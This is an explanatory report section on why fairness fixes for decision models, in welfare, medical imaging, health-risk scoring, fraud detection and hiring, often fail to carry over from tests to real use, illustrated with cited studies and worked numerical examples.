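Reviewers look more closely at a case on appeal, but they see only the cases of people who appeal. Suppose a benefits agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 people appeal and 60 of them win. At least 60 of the refusals were apparently wrong. From the appeal record alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 6%, if the 900 refusals that weren't appealed were all right, to 96%, if they were all wrong.

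The 60% success rate could be misleading in either direction. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the agency look worse than it is. But if the people least able to appeal are also those whose cases the model handles worst, most of its errors could be among refusals that nobody contests. Some successful appeals also depend on documents the claimant sent in later, so the original reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on the evidence available.

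## Why test results fail to carry over into use

In its last test on stored applications, Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally, but in the live pilot it wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants. Language models that seem even-handed on simple prompts can favour one group again when the prompt includes a real company's details. The language models' bias returns because the test prompts differ from the realistic ones, and a similar difference between stored and live applications may explain the Amsterdam result. Tests also mislead when the model is trained to predict the wrong thing, when nobody sees some of the outcomes, and when a group is too small for reliable results.

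### Distribution shift

Suppose a hospital's model flags 70% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, among both men and women, and 20% of each sex is sick. The model flags 22% of each sex (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10%). At a second hospital, 20% of men but 40% of women are sick. With the same error rates, the model now flags 22% of men and 34% of women, so its selection rates are no longer equal.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that equal error rates stay equal when base rates change, provided each group of patients keeps the same profile in the data the model uses. Sick women at the new hospital must resemble sick women at the old one, and likewise for sick men and for healthy patients of each sex. Equal selection rates generally don't stay equal under these conditions.

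Fairness measured in testing often fails to carry over to a different population. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model on about 12,000 US cases to recognise 26 skin conditions. On other US cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older, and patients of the same age and sex had a different mix of conditions. Photos of the same condition also differed between the two countries. Most remedies for distribution shift assume that only one of these factors changes.

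The same researchers took a model that predicts long intensive-care stays and moved it from a Boston hospital's general units to its cardiac units. The model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others in the general units but better than others in the cardiac units. Checking only the size of the largest gap between age groups would have missed this change, because the gap stayed at about 7 points.

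Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether de-biasing carries over to new data. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training or one of several alternatives, and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. De-biasing worked well on the Boston X-rays. When ordinary models were used to detect an enlarged heart, the share of cases they missed differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Two de-biasing methods closed this gap with little loss of overall performance.

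Models that performed better in Boston also performed better elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three the correlation was positive but weak. In the other eight, fairness carried over reasonably well. For example, when models diagnosed fluid around the lungs, the correlation between their fairness across age groups in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98.

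In one of their examples, an ordinary model trained at Stanford wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women, because the model's error rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men.

Checking a model's accuracy at a new site therefore doesn't show whether it is fair there. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* similarly reports that the fairness of intensive-care models varied between US hospitals in a different pattern from their accuracy.

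### Methods that held up at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model whose internal activity contains the least information about a patient's group is a better rule than choosing the one with the smallest gap in a hospital's own tests. Adversarial training, which tries to remove this information, gave the smallest average gaps at outside sites. But only two of the six X-ray collections recorded race, so the evidence on race comes from a single outside collection.

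Parikh and colleagues argue that removing group information completely would backfire. If a model's internal activity contains no information about group membership, the model must select members of each group at the same rate, which makes error rates unequal when the groups' base rates differ. On a Dutch dataset, full removal raised the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31. Removing group information separately among people with and without the predicted property reduced the gap to 3 points, with almost no loss of performance. On a crime dataset, however, this version raised the gap from 20 points to 28.

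One suggested explanation for earlier studies' good results is that their methods left in some of the information they were meant to remove. If so, a hospital that refines adversarial training until it removes all of that information could lose the benefit.

Adding synthetic images has also worked at an outside site. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained an image generator on about 200,000 X-rays from Stanford and used its output to train a diagnostic model. On X-rays from a Maryland collection not used to train the generator, the performance gap between men and women was 44.6% smaller than with an ordinary model, and average performance rose by 5.2%. The Maryland data did not include race. *FairGen* (2026), which describes a more recent method of this kind, reports trade-offs between fairness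 measures on three outside datasets rather than consistent gains.

Tests on independent data or in live use are still uncommon. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of ways to reduce bias in medical AI. Its table lists four that tested the method on data from an independent source and one that partly did. None tested it on new patients during live use.

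### The wrong target

De-biasing equalises errors in predicting whatever label the engineers chose. Suppose 40 of 100 White patients and 40 of 100 Black patients need extra care. All 40 of those White patients have high medical bills, but only 25 of the Black patients do, because the other 15 have trouble getting to a doctor. A model that predicts high bills perfectly makes no errors for either group, so equalising error rates changes nothing. Yet the model misses 15 of the Black patients who need extra care and none of the White patients who do.

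*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help. The tool predicted health costs, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the tool was less likely to flag Black patients who qualified for extra help because Black patients' recorded costs were similar to those of healthier White patients.

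To estimate the effect of removing the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also tried to fix the bias with a new target that combined health with cost. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that this reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score.

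The 84% is an expected effect, because the researchers calculated it from records and did not follow patients the new version selected. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a US government review (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), classes the work as a modelling study and warns that such results may not match clinical practice, where staff can depart from an algorithm. No published study appears to have examined whether patients became healthier after the change.

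The developer, Optum, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use other data to select patients (Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*). If staff already used these data to correct some of the bias, both the original harm and the benefit of the fix would be smaller than the scores suggest. The study covered only one academic medical centre, so the bias could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

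By contrast, the government review describes a study of lung transplants that measured what happened to patients. Before the US introduced a new score for allocating lungs, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards, 14.0% and 13.3% did. Because the study compared two periods, other improvements in care may have contributed to the drop. The score was also a new way to allocate lungs, not a fix for a biased model. Still, the study shows that researchers can measure patients' health after an algorithm changes.

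Finding a bad target may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, using only 1,024 patient records. The method can help an organisation choose the least biased outcome it has recorded, but it can't supply a better one if every recorded outcome is biased.

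### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many organisations can observe an outcome only if they make a particular decision. An employer learns how well applicants work only if it hires them, and a court can't learn whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and credit.

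Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups. It investigates 200 from group A and 100 from group B, and finds fraud in 30% of the investigated claims from each group. The agency doesn't know how much fraud there is among the claims it didn't investigate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims investigated | 200 | 100 |
| Fraud found | 60 | 30 |
| Share of fraud caught, if the other claims are all honest | 60/60 = 100% | 30/30 = 100% |
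| Share caught, if each group has 100 fraudulent claims | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Share caught, if A has 200 and B has 40 | 60/200 = 30% | 30/40 = 75% |

The same records are consistent with equal treatment or with a large gap in either direction. If the agency treats uninvestigated claims as honest, group A also appears to commit fraud twice as often as group B (6% against 3%). A new model trained on these records would learn to send more investigators to group A, even if the two groups commit fraud at the same rate. Testing the model against the same records would not reveal the mistake.

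*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies this treatment of missing outcomes as one way past bias carries over into a model. But bias can also reverse. If managers hired women only when they were exceptional but hired ordinary men, the women hired would perform better on average. A model trained only on the performance of the people hired could favour women.

Measuring the problem in a real agency is hard because it requires the missing outcomes. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) instead used experiments that deliberately gave some records false fraud labels. The false labels made models less fair when they further raised the disadvantaged group's apparent fraud rate, but fairer when they brought the two groups' apparent rates together. The experiments don't show how large either effect is in practice.

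*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) discusses a remedy in which the organisation makes some decisions at random and gives those cases more weight. In the example, the agency could investigate 40 randomly chosen claims from the 800 it left alone in group A, and count each one as 20 claims. If it found 2 frauds, it would estimate that it had missed 40 frauds among the 800.

The estimate would be very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 135 missed frauds. Checking more claims would narrow the interval, but would also put more innocent people through an investigation. Random approvals would cost lenders money, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random.

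### Small groups and missing data

Suppose 30 men and 30 women apply for a job, and a model recommends 15 of the men and 12 of the women. The impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.80, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. A standard 95% interval comes from dividing and multiplying the ratio by this factor:

factor = exp(1.96 × √((1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂))

Here p is a group's selection rate and x is the number of people selected from it. For this job, the square root is √(0.6/12 + 0.5/15) = 0.29 and the factor is 1.76, so the interval runs from 0.45 to 1.41. The model's true selection rate for women might be anywhere from 45% of the men's rate to 41% above it.

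| Applicants in each group | Measured impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.45 to 1.41 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.85 |

With so few people, the result also depends on the method of calculation. The formula in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) would give a range of about 0.35 to 1.25 for the same 60 applicants. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that repeatedly resampling the data, another common method, is unreliable for extremely small groups.

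*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends reporting an interval for each group instead of a single ratio or difference. In this example, the intervals would be roughly 33% to 67% for men and 25% to 58% for women, which makes it obvious how little can be concluded from the data. Error rates are even less certain. If only 12 of the 30 women are qualified, the share of qualified women the model misses is calculated from just those 12. An employer could combine several jobs to get a larger sample, but this can hide a gap in one of them.

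Missing data, which made many of the New York audits unreliable, causes a different kind of uncertainty, which doesn't shrink as more people apply. If one applicant in seven hasn't stated their sex, the range of possible impact ratios is as wide for 7,000 applicants as for 70 with the same selection rates.

A de-biasing method can also help the wrong people when groups are small or unknown. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested fixes for a vendor's early-warning system, and two of them automatically treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. For gender, that group was apparently the 42 people whose gender was unknown. One of the fixes changed 1,688 outputs when applied to gender.

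### How an expected 50% cut can become 18%

In a hypothetical example, a firm uses a model and recruiters together to choose whom to interview, and it interviews 50% of men and 30% of women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A vendor de-biases the model and finds in an offline test that the gap halves.

| Step | Assumption | Cut in the gap | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test | The fix halves the gap on stored applications | 50% | 10.0 points |
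| Partial coverage | 80% of men and women go through the fixed model, and the rest still face a 20-point gap | 40% | 12.0 points |
| Imperfect transfer | On live applicants, the fix achieves 60% of the cut it achieved in the test | 24% | 15.2 points |
| Overrides | Recruiters undo a quarter of the remaining improvement | 18% | 16.4 points |

The final reduction is 50% × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 18%. None of the assumptions is extreme, but together they lower the expected benefit by almost two-thirds.

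Multiplying the numbers assumes that the steps don't affect each other. If the applicants who bypass the fixed model are applying for the jobs with the widest gaps, the cut will be smaller. The last two steps could also have the opposite effect. In the experiments, reviewers varied widely in how closely they followed advice, and the recruiters at Jobindex made the model's list more balanced. If this firm's recruiters increased the improvement by a quarter instead of undoing a quarter, the cut would be 30%. If the fix widened the gap for live applicants, there would be no cut.

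The firm might not be able to detect an 18% cut in the gap. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women under each version of the model, the 95% margin of error on the change in the gap is about 6 points, which is larger than the 3.6-point change. With 5,000 of each, the margin falls to about 2.7 points.

The result also depends on what it is compared with, as in the first section's example. Suppose the gap was 24 points last year, when the firm was filling different jobs, and would be 14 points if recruiters worked without a model.

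| Comparison | Gap in the comparison | Gap with the fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed model, same recruiters and jobs | 20 points | 16.4 points | 18% smaller |
| The same, counting only applicants the fixed model screened | 20 points | 15.5 points | 22.5% smaller |
| Last year's interviews | 24 points | 16.4 points | 32% smaller |
| Recruiters without a model | 14 points | 16.4 points | 17% larger |

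The vendor could truthfully report that the gap had fallen by 32% since last year, although more than half of that fall came from the change in jobs. A rejected applicant could correctly object that the gap was still wider than it would have been without the model.
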